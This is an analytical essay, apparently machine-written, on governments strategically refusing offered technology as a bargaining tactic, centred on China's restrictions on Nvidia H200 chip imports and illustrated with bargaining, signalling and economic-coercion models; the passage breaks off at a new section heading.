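# Strategic refusal of offered technology as a bargaining tactic in AI diplomacy

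## What strategic refusal is and how it can be told from other refusals

Strategic refusal is when a government turns down or restricts an offered technology that it could use, in order to improve its later terms or position. The government may expect the seller to come back with a lower price or fewer conditions. It may also want time to build its own version. In AI diplomacy, where governments deal with each other over who may build, buy and use AI systems, the technology is mostly specialised computer chips. The leading case is China's treatment of chips from the American company Nvidia.

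In November 2026, about 600,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips sat in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large-scale imports, according to two unnamed people in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Washington had cleared the H200 for sale to approved Chinese customers. Chinese companies wanted the chips, and Chinese chipmakers could not yet match them. If Beijing was holding out for better terms, it should approve the imports once it is offered them. But if it was reserving customers for Chinese chipmakers, a cheaper or faster Nvidia chip would give it more reason to refuse.

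### AI chips and the two permissions they need

An AI chip does a very large number of simple calculations at once. Developers use thousands of these chips to train a model, adjusting its internal settings to fit a mass of data, and more of them for inference, which means running the finished model for users. This processing power is usually called compute. Its supply is concentrated in a few companies. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, Taiwan's TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors inside them, and two or three companies dominate the fast memory they need, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary.

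Export control is the power of the seller's government to decide what may be exported and to whom. The American rules of October 2022 and October 2023 use performance thresholds to define which chips are restricted. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists abilities that the rules assume but do not provide: verifying who uses a chip after its sale, detecting its diversion through a third country, and stopping a barred buyer from renting equivalent compute online. A government can also attach conditions to the exports it permits. For the H200, Wang and Delach report in *Acceleration or Autonomy?* that the US government takes 25% of the revenue, requires an outside laboratory to check the chips' capabilities, and caps sales to China at half the number sold to American customers.

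The buyer's government has a matching power to approve imports. In July 2026 Chinese companies had to tell officials how many H200s they wanted and why, according to *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (The Straits Times, 2026). *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) reported that the companies also had to explain why a Chinese chip would not do. By August Beijing was issuing import licences case by case. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that most of each company's American-licensed allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland.

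Chips can lawfully reach a Chinese data centre only if both governments agree and a buyer places an order. Low deliveries alone therefore do not prove a refusal, and an analyst must first establish which government stopped the shipments. In July 2026 the US commerce official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that very few H200s had gone to China (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). Beijing had by then been holding back purchases for months, but the US caused part of the delay in February, when, according to Wang and Delach, the State Department stalled licences while it pressed for tighter rules.

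### Offers, refusals, restrictions and conditions

An offer is a technology that one government is willing to give or sell to another country, or to let its companies sell there, on certain terms. That government is the offering state, even when a company makes the sale. Some offers are gifts or subsidies. Clare, Manning and Dennis, in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, use the term benefit sharing for efforts to widen international access to AI's economic and social benefits, whether through chips, finished systems or money. They warn that some of these arrangements could leave recipients dependent on leading AI states, which might use that dependence to influence them, so a government may have reason to refuse a technology even when it is free.

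A refusal rejects the technology on all the terms then available, while a restriction lets some of it in but limits the quantity, the users, the purpose or the place. Beijing's conduct in 2026 was a restriction, since several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s by November. In *No relief*, a study of humanitarian aid, Grossman (2024) points out that leaders can also refuse quietly, by stalling and playing down the need for help. Sudan's government did this during the 1985 famine, presenting conditions as normal until that was no longer credible.

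Conditional acceptance works as a bargaining tactic only when the offering state can meet the condition. *The effects of rejecting aid on recipients' reputations* (Carnegie and Dolan, 2020) describes how Sri Lanka turned away a 150-person Israeli rescue mission after the 2004 tsunami because it included military personnel. Israel responded to the objection, and Sri Lanka accepted a smaller delegation of 60 soldiers. In December 2025, according to Geopolitechs' *To Buy or Not to Buy?*, Beijing was considering tying each company's H200 quota to the number of Chinese chips it bought. Washington could do nothing to satisfy that condition, because it depended on the companies' purchases.

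Offering states set conditions too, and many of these need verification, which means checking that the parties to an agreement comply. For AI, this usually begins with knowing where the chips are. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends that governments start tracking them closely. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) surveys verification proposals, including inspections of chip factories and a registry of chip locations. A state that turns down chips on these terms may be objecting to the inspections rather than to the chips themselves.

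### Five motives

A government that wants the technology may hold out for better terms, such as a lower price, a newer model, fewer conditions, or a concession on another issue like tariffs. It can do this without haggling. Grossman argues that poor governments often forgo humanitarian aid after droughts because asking for it makes them look incompetent to donors. They would rather protect their chances of getting development aid, which lasts longer and gives them more control over the money.

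A government that wants to protect its domestic industry has a reason to refuse even excellent terms. Wang and Delach found this argument throughout Chinese commentary on the H200, which held that local chipmakers needed a large market, experience in real data centres and user feedback, and that Nvidia's return would deprive them of all three. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, also thought Beijing was favouring its own chips, according to Transport Topics' *China Turns Away Nvidia H200 Despite US Export Approval*.

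A government that refuses technology on security grounds may fear that the technology itself will do harm, or that the supplier will cut it off. The first fear arose in July 2025, when China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoors" in the H20, a weaker chip made to comply with American export rules. Nvidia denied any wrongdoing. The second had a basis in April 2025, when Washington halted H20 exports without warning. Measures that a state takes in advance to limit the damage from a cut-off make up an anti-coercion policy. A thorough inspection might settle the worry about backdoors but not the fear of a cut-off, and Nvidia cannot credibly promise continued supply while Washington can withdraw the export licence.

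The idea of a status motive comes from research on disaster relief. In Carnegie and Dolan's model, capable governments refuse help because they can manage without it and find it a nuisance to handle. Some governments that need help then copy them to look self-sufficient. Copying them is worthwhile only if observers find it believable and the government values its standing more than the relief. Carnegie and Dolan interpret India's refusals since the 2004 tsunami this way.

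Domestic and bureaucratic politics can produce a refusal that has little to do with the offering state. Leaders sometimes block relief to punish opponents at home, which Grossman considers a likely explanation for refusals in civil conflicts. Ministries and companies in the same country can also want different things, as when Alibaba and ByteDance hoped to get H200s while Chinese officials hesitated. Other states may mistake the outcome of such a disagreement for a deliberate signal.

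Of these motives, holding out for better terms, protecting an industry and guarding against a cut-off make a refusal strategic, because in each case the government gives up something now to improve its position later. Refusing a chip because it contains a backdoor is ordinary caution. A refusal made for status is strategic if the government wants the esteem for what it will bring, but not if it wants the esteem for its own sake. A strategic refusal is a bargaining move only if the government is trying to change what the other side offers.

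A refusal often has several motives at once. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese telecommunications commentator quoted by Geopolitechs, cited unreliable supply, possible backdoors and the adequacy of Chinese chips in a single case against buying. MERICS's *In taking H200 chips, Beijing balances self-reliance goals with AI growth* describes Beijing as letting a few important developers buy while pushing for self-sufficiency. According to BGR's *China Is Cracking Down On Nvidia Graphics Cards (For Good Reasons)* (2026), different observers suggested industrial policy, security and bargaining tactics as reasons for the import limits in early 2026.

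### Why official explanations seldom settle the matter

Governments that refuse for different motives tend to make the same public statement. Carnegie and Dolan reviewed news coverage of dozens of refusals of disaster aid and found that most governments said they needed no help, to avoid offending anyone. Beijing revealed even less about the H200. Its foreign ministry replied in December 2025, "We have noted the relevant reports", and spoke of mutually beneficial cooperation. Geopolitechs expected Beijing to issue the actual decision as "window guidance", informal instructions to companies rather than a published rule.

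A franker statement from the buyer might not help much. Suppose that the offering state improved its terms whenever a buyer threatened to walk away. Every buyer would then make the threat, including those who would gladly have taken the original offer, so the offering state would learn nothing from it. Fearon makes this argument in *Rationalist Explanations for War* about states that bargain under the threat of war. He notes that statements that carry no penalty can affect the outcome in some other kinds of bargaining, so the result does not make all diplomatic statements worthless, but it is a reason to look at conduct first.

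### Five tests

Five questions about the refusing state's conduct help to distinguish its motives. Did it say what terms it would accept? Did it accept when the terms improved? Did it suffer real losses by refusing? Did it build a substitute? Did it refuse some offers but accept others?

When Washington said in mid-2025 that it would allow H20 sales, China's commerce ministry urged it to keep lifting restrictions and complained about American guidance against Chinese-made Ascend chips. That comes close to setting conditions, but the ministry did not say that Chinese companies would buy the H20 if they were met. This omission is weak evidence of whether a refusal is strategic, because governments can set conditions in private, and a government that will never accept can still set impossible ones.

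The strongest sign that a refusal was bargaining is that the country accepts after the offer improves and nothing else has changed. These conditions are hard to meet, because a shortage can lead a country to accept even an unchanged offer. Beijing began to ease its limits on the H200 in July 2026, and Shi Shenchang, a Shanghai lawyer quoted by Feng, thought the likely reason was that Chinese chips could not fill the country's computing gap in the near term.

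The question about cost rests on the idea of a costly signal, an act that convinces others because a party with different needs would lose too much by imitating it. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways to send one. Leaders can sink costs by spending money in advance, as when they mobilise troops, or they can tie their hands, so that they will suffer at home if they back down. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek) adds instalment costs and reducible costs. A chip refusal looks most like an instalment cost, since the refusing state loses some computing power every month it holds out.

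Refusing the chips appears to have caused a real loss in China. By the end of October 2026, sellers on the unofficial market were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier, according to one of AsiaOne's unnamed sources. But demand for AI was also rising, so the refusal cannot account for the whole increase, and companies pay the higher price while ministries make the decision. Even proof of a loss would show only that the government wanted something else more than the chips, which could be a better offer or a domestic industry.

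A government that builds a substitute is probably not bluffing, because substitutes take years and a great deal of money. Wang and Delach put Beijing's support for local chipmaking at as much as $70 billion. Such spending is consistent with protection and anti-coercion policy, but also with bargaining, because a buyer with a workable alternative can wait for a better offer. These motives are easier to tell apart if a good offer arrives before the substitute is ready, since a bargainer should accept it while a government that wants independence should still hesitate.

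Selectivity may be the most useful of the five. Grossman observes that a general dislike of foreign meddling cannot explain why the same leader refuses aid on one occasion and accepts it on another. Carnegie and Dolan, who study status, count only blanket refusals because a state that accepted some offers would not look self-sufficient. What a government refuses and what it accepts are therefore clues to its motive. A government that feared backdoors would keep foreign chips out of sensitive systems, whatever the task, while one that wanted to protect its industry would keep them out wherever a local product could do the job. In July 2026 Beijing reportedly wanted companies to use H200s for training and to prefer Chinese processors for inference. A Chinese cloud company's representative had told the magazine Caixin that domestic chips could already handle some inference work. Beijing's preference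 is closer to what a government protecting its industry would choose, although one worried about supply might choose much the same.

### What each kind of evidence can show about a motive

In a formal model, the analyst assumes a motive and works out what a government with that motive would do. The model can show under what conditions a refusal would make sense, but not that any actual government had the motive. Models that assume different motives can also predict the same refusal.

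Carnegie and Dolan ran experiments on how audiences react to a refusal. American respondents who were told that India had declined earthquake relief rated India's status slightly higher than other American respondents did. The same information did not affect Indian respondents. The result supports the claim that a refusal can raise a country's standing abroad, but it does not show that Indian officials refused for that purpose.

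Statistics on many refusals can rule out simple explanations. *Rejecting the gift horse* (2010), a study of disaster-aid refusals from 1982 to 2006, found that poorer states were less likely to refuse than wealthier ones, but need alone did not explain the decisions. Researchers have to use proxies for motive. Carnegie and Dolan use military spending as a proxy for the desire for status, and acknowledge that it may also reflect the threats a government faces. They exclude refusals of a single country's aid and refusals over conditions, and they count a government that first refused and later accepted as having refused. These choices suit a study of status but are a problem for studying bargaining, because they remove or obscure cases in which a government might have been holding out for something better.

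Case histories can show the order of events, which the test of acceptance requires, and old archives sometimes hold what officials told one another. But nobody can rerun a negotiation without the refusal, so a better offer that followed might have come anyway. For the chip dispute of 2025 and 2026, the archives are closed, and most of what outsiders know comes from unnamed people and from officials with an interest in how the dispute is portrayed. Accounts also differ depending on which stage of the process they describe. Wang and Delach report that early in 2026 Beijing authorised 400,000 H200s for three companies, which had not yet turned the approvals into orders. Feng, writing in July, describes months in which Beijing deliberately restricted purchases. Both accounts can be accurate, since a permit may carry terms that deter buyers, but each on its own would give a very different impression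 of what Beijing wanted.

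## When refusing an offer improves the terms: bargaining models

A government that turns down an offer goes without the technology for as long as it holds out, so a better offer has to make up for that loss. Bargaining models from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, give a way to work out when a better offer would do so. These models start from a surplus, the total that two parties gain by trading. Muthoo (2000), in *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory*, uses the example of a house that its owner would sell for as little as £50,000 and a buyer would buy for up to £70,000. The surplus is £20,000. Both want a sale, but every extra pound on the price moves a pound of surplus from the buyer to the owner.

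### Alternating offers

Much of the later work builds on the model in Rubinstein's *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (1982). Two players divide a pie. One proposes a division, and the other either accepts it or rejects it and makes the next proposal. They alternate, with no deadline, until one of them accepts. Both are impatient, and a discount factor measures how impatient they are. With a discount factor of 0.9, a gain that arrives one period late is worth nine tenths of the same gain today. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) points out that much the same arithmetic applies if each refusal instead carries a 10 percent chance that the talks will collapse.

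Suppose the offering state is the seller, which proposes first, and the state that may refuse is the buyer. They are dividing a surplus of 100, and both have a discount factor of 0.9. Let P be the amount a proposer can get. If the buyer refuses, it becomes the proposer one period later and gets P, which is worth 0.9P today. The seller therefore has to concede 0.9P and keeps 100 − 0.9P. Since the seller is also a proposer, this amount must equal P, so P = 100/1.9, or about 52.6. The buyer gets the other 47.4. The seller gets slightly more because it proposes first.

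This division comes from the only equilibrium, the only pair of strategies in which neither player could gain by changing course at any stage. Binmore and colleagues give a short proof by Shaked and Sutton. Let M be the largest share that a proposer gets in any equilibrium and m the smallest. A responder can always refuse and get at least 0.9m, so M is at most 100 − 0.9m. A responder can never get more than 0.9M by refusing, so m is at least 100 − 0.9M. Together, these limits mean that M − m is at most 0.9 times itself, so M and m must be equal.

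In this equilibrium, the buyer gets better terms because it could refuse and make a counteroffer. A seller who made all the offers would keep nearly everything. But the buyer accepts the first offer, so an actual refusal needs some further explanation, such as the seller not knowing how badly the buyer wants the goods.

The terms also depend on who loses less by waiting. If the buyer's discount factor rises to 0.95 while the seller's stays at 0.9, the buyer's share goes from 47.4 to about 65.5. When each period of delay costs a fixed sum instead of a fraction, Rubinstein found that a first proposer whose cost is even slightly lower than the other player's gets everything.

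A party can sometimes prepare in advance to wait longer for a deal. Muthoo's examples are a union that builds up a strike fund and Margaret Thatcher's government in Britain, which had the Coal Board stockpile a year's worth of coal before confronting the miners. A government that stocks up on foreign chips before refusing more of them would be doing the same. Muthoo doubts that poor countries can prepare much in this way, and thinks their greater hurry to settle is one reason they get worse trade deals.

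### Outside options and inside options

An outside option is what a party gets by leaving the negotiation for good, for example by going to another supplier. In the alternating-offers model, an outside option improves a party's terms only if it is worth more than what the party would get by staying. Suppose the buyer can leave straight after turning down an offer and would get 30 elsewhere. The division doesn't change, because the buyer gets 47.4 by staying. If the buyer could get 60 elsewhere, it would leave unless it were offered at least that much, so the seller has to concede 60 and keeps 40.

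Economists used to give each party the value of its outside option and then divide what was left, which would have turned the buyer's 30 into about 65. *An Outside Option Experiment* (Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, 1989) compared this approach in the laboratory with the prediction that an option matters only if someone would take it, and that prediction performed well.

The prediction depends on when a party may leave. In the version above, a party can leave only after hearing an offer, so the other side always has a last chance to save the deal. Binmore and colleagues describe another version, in which a party can leave as soon as the other side rejects its proposal. That party can present its proposal as final, and the other side believes this in some equilibria but not in others. A seller whose government is threatening to withdraw an export licence is in roughly this position.

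An inside option is what a party gets in each period while the talks go on without a deal. For example, the owner of a house can live in it while haggling over the price. Muthoo, in *Inside Options* (1999), models this as a steady flow of benefit that lasts until the sale. At a discount factor of 0.9, a benefit of 3 in every period is worth 30 in total, the same as the outside option that made no difference. But the buyer can collect this benefit without leaving the talks, so it can credibly threaten to go on refusing. The two sides then bargain only over the remaining 70, and an equal split gives the buyer 30 + 35 = 65 and the seller 35. An exactly equal split assumes that offers follow each other quickly. At a discount factor of 0.9 and with the seller moving first, the buyer gets about 63.

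Domestic chips are an outside option if the state would give up imports for good, and an inside option if its companies can use them while negotiations continue. So chips that are too weak to justify giving up imports can still help the state get better terms when it buys foreign ones.

A country's own chips help it negotiate a lower price for foreign ones only to the extent that the imports would replace them. If the country would run both together, it gets the output of its own chips with or without a deal, so having them gives the seller no reason to lower the price. A buyer's bargaining position should therefore be strongest for the kinds of computing that its own chips already do tolerably well.

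If other customers will take the seller's chips while the two sides bargain, the seller has an inside option too, and that works against the buyer. But once either side has a good enough outside option, inside options stop mattering. A buyer who could get 70 elsewhere would get 70 whether or not it had usable chips at home.

### Refusal when the seller does not know the buyer's needs

Suppose a buyer values a shipment at either 100 or 60, and only the buyer knows which. The seller asks for 80 now and will take 50 later. A buyer who values the shipment at 60 would lose 20 by paying 80, so it waits. A buyer who values it at 100 gains 20 by paying now and 50 by waiting, but the gain from waiting loses 10% of its value each period. It is worth 21.5 in today's terms after eight periods and 19.4 after nine, so this buyer prefers to pay 80 only if the lower price is at least nine periods away. If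 the price will fall sooner, both types of buyer refuse, and the seller can't tell from a refusal which type it faces.

The seller may find it hard to make the buyer wait that long. If everyone expects a nine-period wait, the needier buyer pays at once, so a refusal on the first day identifies the less needy buyer. The seller would then rather sell for 50 immediately than wait nine periods. But a needy buyer who foresaw this would also refuse, and the seller could no longer tell the two apart by a refusal.

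Admati and Perry (1987), in *Strategic Delay in Bargaining*, let the bargainers choose how long to wait between offers. Binmore and colleagues describe a version in which a party that refuses also decides when it will make its counter-offer, and nobody can propose anything in between. A buyer who loses little by waiting stays away just long enough that a buyer who loses more would rather have settled. This works only if the seller initially thinks the buyer is fairly likely to be the kind that loses more. Admati and Perry found that the delay persists even when offers could follow each other almost instantly. Cramton's *Strategic Delay in Bargaining* (1992) extends the reasoning to sellers, who are also less willing to wait when they expect to gain a lot from the trade. A government might make itself unavailable in this way by sending an import decision to a long security review.

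Some evidence suggests that delay works this way among ordinary traders. Fong's *The Effects of Delay in Bargaining* uses data from millions of eBay negotiations to measure the causal effect of delay. The longer a buyer delayed, the more likely the seller was to accept the buyer's offer. When sellers delayed, the negotiation was more likely to fail. These effects appeared even with cheap goods and with delays of under six hours, which is more than the nine-period example would suggest. Unlike a typical eBay buyer, however, a government that wants advanced chips may not be able to find another seller.

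Delay is also a wasteful way to convey information. Muthoo compares it to a strike that goes on until the union believes the firm cannot afford higher wages, and notes that the firm might have avoided the strike by showing the union its accounts. A government could likewise show a seller how well its domestic chips perform by sharing test results, though it may prefer to keep them secret.

The example also assumes that every buyer is holding out for a lower price. A government that refuses because it fears a later cut-off, or because it is protecting its own chipmakers, might keep refusing however long the talks last. A seller who mistook it for a buyer waiting for a discount would cut the price without winning the sale.

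### Tying hands and sinking costs

Besides waiting, a state can make a refusal convincing by sinking costs or tying its hands, the two kinds of costly signal that Fearon distinguished. Sunk costs are lost whatever happens next, so they do not change what leaders will want later. Leaders who tie their hands are penalized only if they back down, usually through audience costs, the political damage they suffer at home for failing to carry out a threat or promise. In the equilibria of Fearon's models, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal. A government that refuses chips could sink costs by cancelling orders and forfeiting the deposits, or tie its hands by promising voters that it will never buy on the present terms.

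*An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) gives an example of how a buyer can lower a price by committing himself to refuse anything higher. The buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house, and the seller knows it. The buyer then makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any price above $16,000 would now cost him more than $21,000, so he would rather go without the house. The seller can accept $16,000 or keep the house. However, the seller can undermine the bet by offering the third party a small sum to cancel it.

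Many actions both use up resources in advance and make it easier to hold out. Slantchev argues that military actions such as mobilising troops do both. A chip factory is similar, since it requires a lot of money upfront and makes it easier to keep refusing once it is running. Its effect on the seller may come less from the money spent than from the buyer's improved inside option.

The computing power that a refusing state gives up each month is an instalment cost, and Quek notes that a state can stop incurring some costs of this type. The seller therefore has to guess how much longer the refusal will last, and the refusing state may need to tie its hands in some other way before anyone believes that it will continue. Small gestures may not be enough, because in Quek's experiments low-cost signals were no more credible than free ones, whether they used sunk costs, tied hands or instalment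 costs. Credibility rose sharply when the costs were high.

### Domestic constraints

As the example of the bet shows, a negotiator can gain by having less freedom. Schelling observed that union officials sometimes stir up their members before wage talks to show management that the officials would lose their positions if they settled for less. Governments do something similar when they make public statements that turn opinion at home against any concession. An American negotiator whose position is fixed by law can hold firm where one with full authority might have to give way, provided Congress will not meet soon enough to change the law.

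Putnam's *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988) developed this into the idea of a two-level game, in which a leader bargains with foreign governments at one table and with domestic parties, ministries and interest groups at another. The agreements that the domestic side would approve form what Putnam calls the win-set. Suppose a buyer and a seller are dividing 100, and each side's domestic supporters will accept any deal that gives their side at least 20. The buyer's share can then be anything from 20 to 80. If the buyer's supporters raise their minimum to 50, the range narrows to 50 to 80, which favours the buyer. If they raise it to 85, no agreement can satisfy both sides.

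A win-set shrinks when the people who have to approve a deal would lose little without one. Putnam expects self-sufficient states to make fewer agreements and to bargain harder over those they do make. Besides giving a government an inside option, working domestic chips might also shrink its win-set.

The seller has to believe the buyer, and Putnam argues that diplomats from an entrenched dictatorship cannot plead domestic pressure as credibly as those from a democracy. But the domestic approval he describes need not involve a vote. In 1930, for example, the Japanese military had a special role in approving the London Naval Treaty. Officials in a one-party state could similarly say that a powerful ministry or the domestic chip industry would block a purchase, although foreigners would have trouble checking the claim.

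Pleading political weakness too convincingly can also hurt a negotiator. If the seller doubts that the buyer's government could get any deal approved, it will value an agreement less and ask for more in return. The buyer does best when the seller believes that the deal on the table would pass but that one slightly worse for the buyer would fail. Before the 1978 economic summit in Bonn, President Carter sent a senator to Germany, and then explained his political problems to the German chancellor at length. He persuaded the chancellor that he could not lift American oil price controls at once but could do so by 1981.

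The offering state can also use this analysis, because the effect of a concession depends on who receives it as well as on its size. In Putnam's account, a small concession to an undecided group can do more than a large one to a group that already supports the deal. A price cut on chips mainly benefits the companies that already wanted to import them. If domestic chipmakers are behind the refusal, a smaller offer directed at them, such as a technology licence, might achieve more.

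### When a public refusal traps the government that made it

A government that stirs up opinion against an offer may be unable to calm it when the offer improves. Putnam warns that rallying supporters to look tough can permanently change their attitudes and make a later compromise harder to approve. In *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994), Fearon models a crisis in which audience costs rise the longer a public confrontation lasts. Suppose a government would gain 10 by taking the seller's best offer, and the penalty for backing down grows by 2 every month. For the first four months it still gains by accepting, but after the fifth it has to refuse an offer it would have welcomed at the start. The growing penalty also makes the refusal believable, so the government cannot easily gain credibility without risking being forced to refuse a good offer.

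The danger is greater when both sides commit themselves. Schelling imagines two parties who bargain by letter and are bound as soon as they sign. If their letters cross, each has promised to insist on terms that the other has promised to reject, and no sale takes place.

Schelling suggests that a state can escape such a commitment by reinterpreting its original promise so that the concession appears consistent with it. A government that had sworn off a foreign company's chips might rent computing power from a data centre abroad, or import a few chips for research. The other side can help by agreeing that the promise never covered such a case, but it then has to treat the concession as small rather than as a collapse. The state can also widen the negotiation to other subjects, which makes the result hard to compare with its opening demand. With either method, a seller who can see the way out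 in advance will take the commitment less seriously.

A quiet refusal avoids most of this trouble because informal instructions to importers, of the kind observers expected from Beijing over the H200, are easy to reverse without embarrassment. But they also do little to commit a government to its position, since a commitment that rests on reputation requires the audience to know both the demand and the final terms. Public defiance does not prove that a government is bargaining, because, as Putnam notes, leaders can sometimes gain at home simply by rejecting a foreign deal loudly.

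### Several equilibria and the limits of prediction

The single split that Rubinstein's model predicts, 52.6 to 47.4, depends on having only two players who know everything about each other. Binmore and colleagues describe an example, also due to Shaked, in which three players take turns proposing a division and all must agree. If the discount factor is at least 0.5, every possible division of the surplus is an equilibrium. The trade in American chips needs permission from two governments and an order from a company, so a model of it could easily fail to predict a single division too.

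Bargaining models can allow a range of prices even when buyers compete. In *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle*, Abreu and Manea study a seller who can trade with one of two buyers. They show that if the buyers value the good at 100 and 60 and everyone is very patient, the price can be anything from 50 to 100, and there can be delay that reduces the gains from trade. The usual prediction is a sale to the first buyer at 60, because the seller could get that much from the second.

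Each party may also be able to change what the other gets during a disagreement. For instance, the seller's government could tighten controls on chipmaking machinery to make the buyer's domestic chips a poorer inside option. Busch and Wen (1995) show in *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model* that the alternating-offers model can have more than one equilibrium when payoffs during disagreement depend on such choices. Other things being equal, usable domestic chips still help a buyer facing a single seller, but estimating how much they improve the buyer's terms would require knowing which equilibrium the parties expect.

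Private information makes prediction harder still. Binmore and colleagues construct an equilibrium in which the seller is unsure of the buyer's waiting costs and both sides demand the entire surplus for many periods. Each holds out because the other would take any softening as a sign of weakness and insist on worse terms. Eventually they settle somewhere in the middle, without the seller having learned anything about the buyer. Gul and Sonnenschein reject equilibria of this sort as unreasonable. They show that agreement comes almost at once if, among other conditions, players change their behaviour only when they learn something new. Binmore and colleagues object that this condition assumes a long record of tough demands has no effect on what the other side expects next. If their objection is right, two governments could spend months refusing each other's terms without either finding out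 how much the other needs the deal.

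## Refusing because acceptance creates dependence: economic models

In the bargaining models, a buyer turns down an offer to get a better one. A government may also refuse because buying would weaken its position later, once its companies relied on the supplier. *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (Hirschman, 1945) explains how a large country can use trade to gain power over its partners, and compares the theory with Germany's then-recent trading methods. A country that gains from trade would lose those gains if its partner stopped trading, so the partner can ask for something in return for continuing. It can ask for more if the gains are large and the trade would be hard to replace. Germany paid Eastern European exporters more than world prices, which made the trade harder to give up, although Hirschman did not think a large country had to offer generous terms to gain influence.

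Hirschman advised smaller countries not to trade too much with any one great trading country, and devised an index of how concentrated a country's trade was. The modern version squares each partner's share of trade and adds the squares. A country that buys 90 percent of its imports from one supplier and 10 percent from another scores 0.82, while a country with ten equal suppliers scores 0.10. The economists Ernest Liu and David Yang tested Hirschman's predictions with modern data. According to Harvard Gazette's *When global trade is about more than money* (2025), they found that China has outsized influence over its trading partners, while the United States has less than the size of its economy would suggest.

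### How gains from scale become a source of power

Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, add that a supplier's power depends partly on how many others use what it supplies. Their main example is international payments. A payment system is more useful to a bank when many other banks use it, so smaller systems tend to be poor substitutes for the largest one. The country that controls the largest system, which they call the hegemon, can threaten to shut foreign banks out of it. The same reasoning applies to other inputs that improve with scale.

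The model has three stages. First, every government sets taxes, subsidies and restrictions for its own companies. The hegemon then makes each foreign company a final offer, under which the company must pay or change what it buys to keep access to the hegemon's input. In the last stage, the companies produce with whatever inputs they still have. Governments cannot revise their policies after the first stage, because nobody can build a payment system in the middle of a crisis.

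Suppose a company earns 100 with the hegemon's input and 60 with only the home alternative. The hegemon can take up to 40 before the company would rather do without the input, and it takes all of it. It can increase this amount by improving its own input or weakening the alternative, and in the model it does both. It pushes foreign companies to use more of its input, which makes the input more productive for everyone, and discourages them from using the home alternative, which stays small and weak. Clayton and colleagues suggest that a country like China might subsidise its manufactured exports for a similar reason, since cheap imports discourage other countries from producing the goods themselves.

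A government that foresees this knows that its companies will keep only what they could earn without the hegemon. Suppose a company would earn 100 with free access to the hegemon's input and 60 with the home alternative. If the government banned the hegemon's input, the alternative would gain enough users to raise the 60 to 80. Without the ban, the company would keep only 60 of the 100. In the basic model, the best anti-coercion policy is therefore to ban the hegemon's input completely and subsidise the alternative.

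This result is extreme because the hegemon takes the entire gain from trade. In the more general version of the model, governments use less of the hegemon's inputs but do not necessarily give them up. They should do nothing if the alternative does not improve with scale and prices do not respond to policy, because restricting imports then cannot raise what companies would earn on their own. The argument for refusing is strongest where a domestic product would improve a lot with more customers, as the Chinese commentators surveyed by Wang and Delach believed local AI chips would.

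### Fragmentation and the value of restraint

Each government that leaves a shared system makes it less useful to the countries that stay, which gives them more reason to leave too. Clayton and colleagues call this a "fragmentation doom loop". No government takes into account the harm it does to the others by leaving. In the basic model, every country ends up relying on its own system, and all are worse off than if nobody had been able to coerce them.

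The hegemon also loses, since it has nobody left to coerce, so it can gain by limiting its demands. Suppose it commits to taking only 10 percent of what a company earns with access. The company keeps 90, more than the 80 it would earn under a ban, and the hegemon gets 10 instead of nothing. Clayton and colleagues prove that in the basic model, committing to a small enough share always leaves the hegemon better off than making no commitment. They think this helps explain why powerful countries support international organisations whose rules restrict them.

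However, the commitment has to be binding. The model assumes that the hegemon keeps its promise, but the hegemon could take more once other countries rely on its input. Washington's sudden halt to H20 exports gave Chinese officials good reason to doubt a similar promise about chips.

### Why a small second supplier matters

A supplier becomes much more powerful as it approaches control of an entire input. Clayton and colleagues calculate how much the price of a basket of foreign inputs rises when the hegemon withholds its share. If the hegemon controls a share ω of the basket, the price is multiplied by

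(1/(1 − ω))^(1/(σ − 1)),

where σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily buyers can replace one country's version with another's. For financial services they set σ at 1.78. Losing half of the foreign supply then multiplies the price by about 2.4, losing 80 percent multiplies it by about 8, and losing 90 percent by about 19. Other goods are easier to replace. With σ at 6, losing 90 percent of the foreign supply raises the price by only about 58 percent. Companies can also switch to domestic products, so their total losses are smaller than these price rises suggest.

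A country can therefore become much safer by getting even 10 or 20 percent of an input from another supplier. It does not become equally dependent on the new supplier, because a small share gives that supplier little power. This favours restricting a dominant supplier's product over refusing it altogether, since the country gets most of the protection while keeping most of the trade.

Russia may be an example. After the West imposed sanctions in 2014, Russia developed its own messaging system for banks. The share of Russia's imported financial services supplied by the United States and its allies later fell from about 93 percent to about 84 percent. Clayton and colleagues estimate that the allies' financial power over Russia roughly halved, partly because Russia was also spending less of its financial budget abroad. But the data are poor, and another dataset shows only a slight decline in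 the allies' share. Clayton and colleagues do not consider the evidence conclusive.

They also estimate how much profit companies in each country would have lost in 2019 if a hegemon had withheld everything it sold there. With the United States as the hegemon, the loss is 13.8 log points in Mexico (about 13 percent), 2.4 in South Korea and 0.6 in China. With China as the hegemon, it is 6.8 in Vietnam and 3.1 in South Korea. Finance accounts for more than a quarter of American power over Mexico and about half of it over Thailand, whereas nearly all of China's power comes from goods. The 2024 version of *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* warned that measures based on goods trade alone greatly underestimate American power.

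The figure of 0.6 is a poor guide to AI chips and may understate what China has to fear from an American cut-off. The main estimates combine all goods and non-financial services, which can hide a bottleneck in a specific supply chain such as semiconductors. They also assume that companies have had time to find substitutes, but a developer who loses access to advanced chips mid-project may not have that time.

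### Threatening companies or their government

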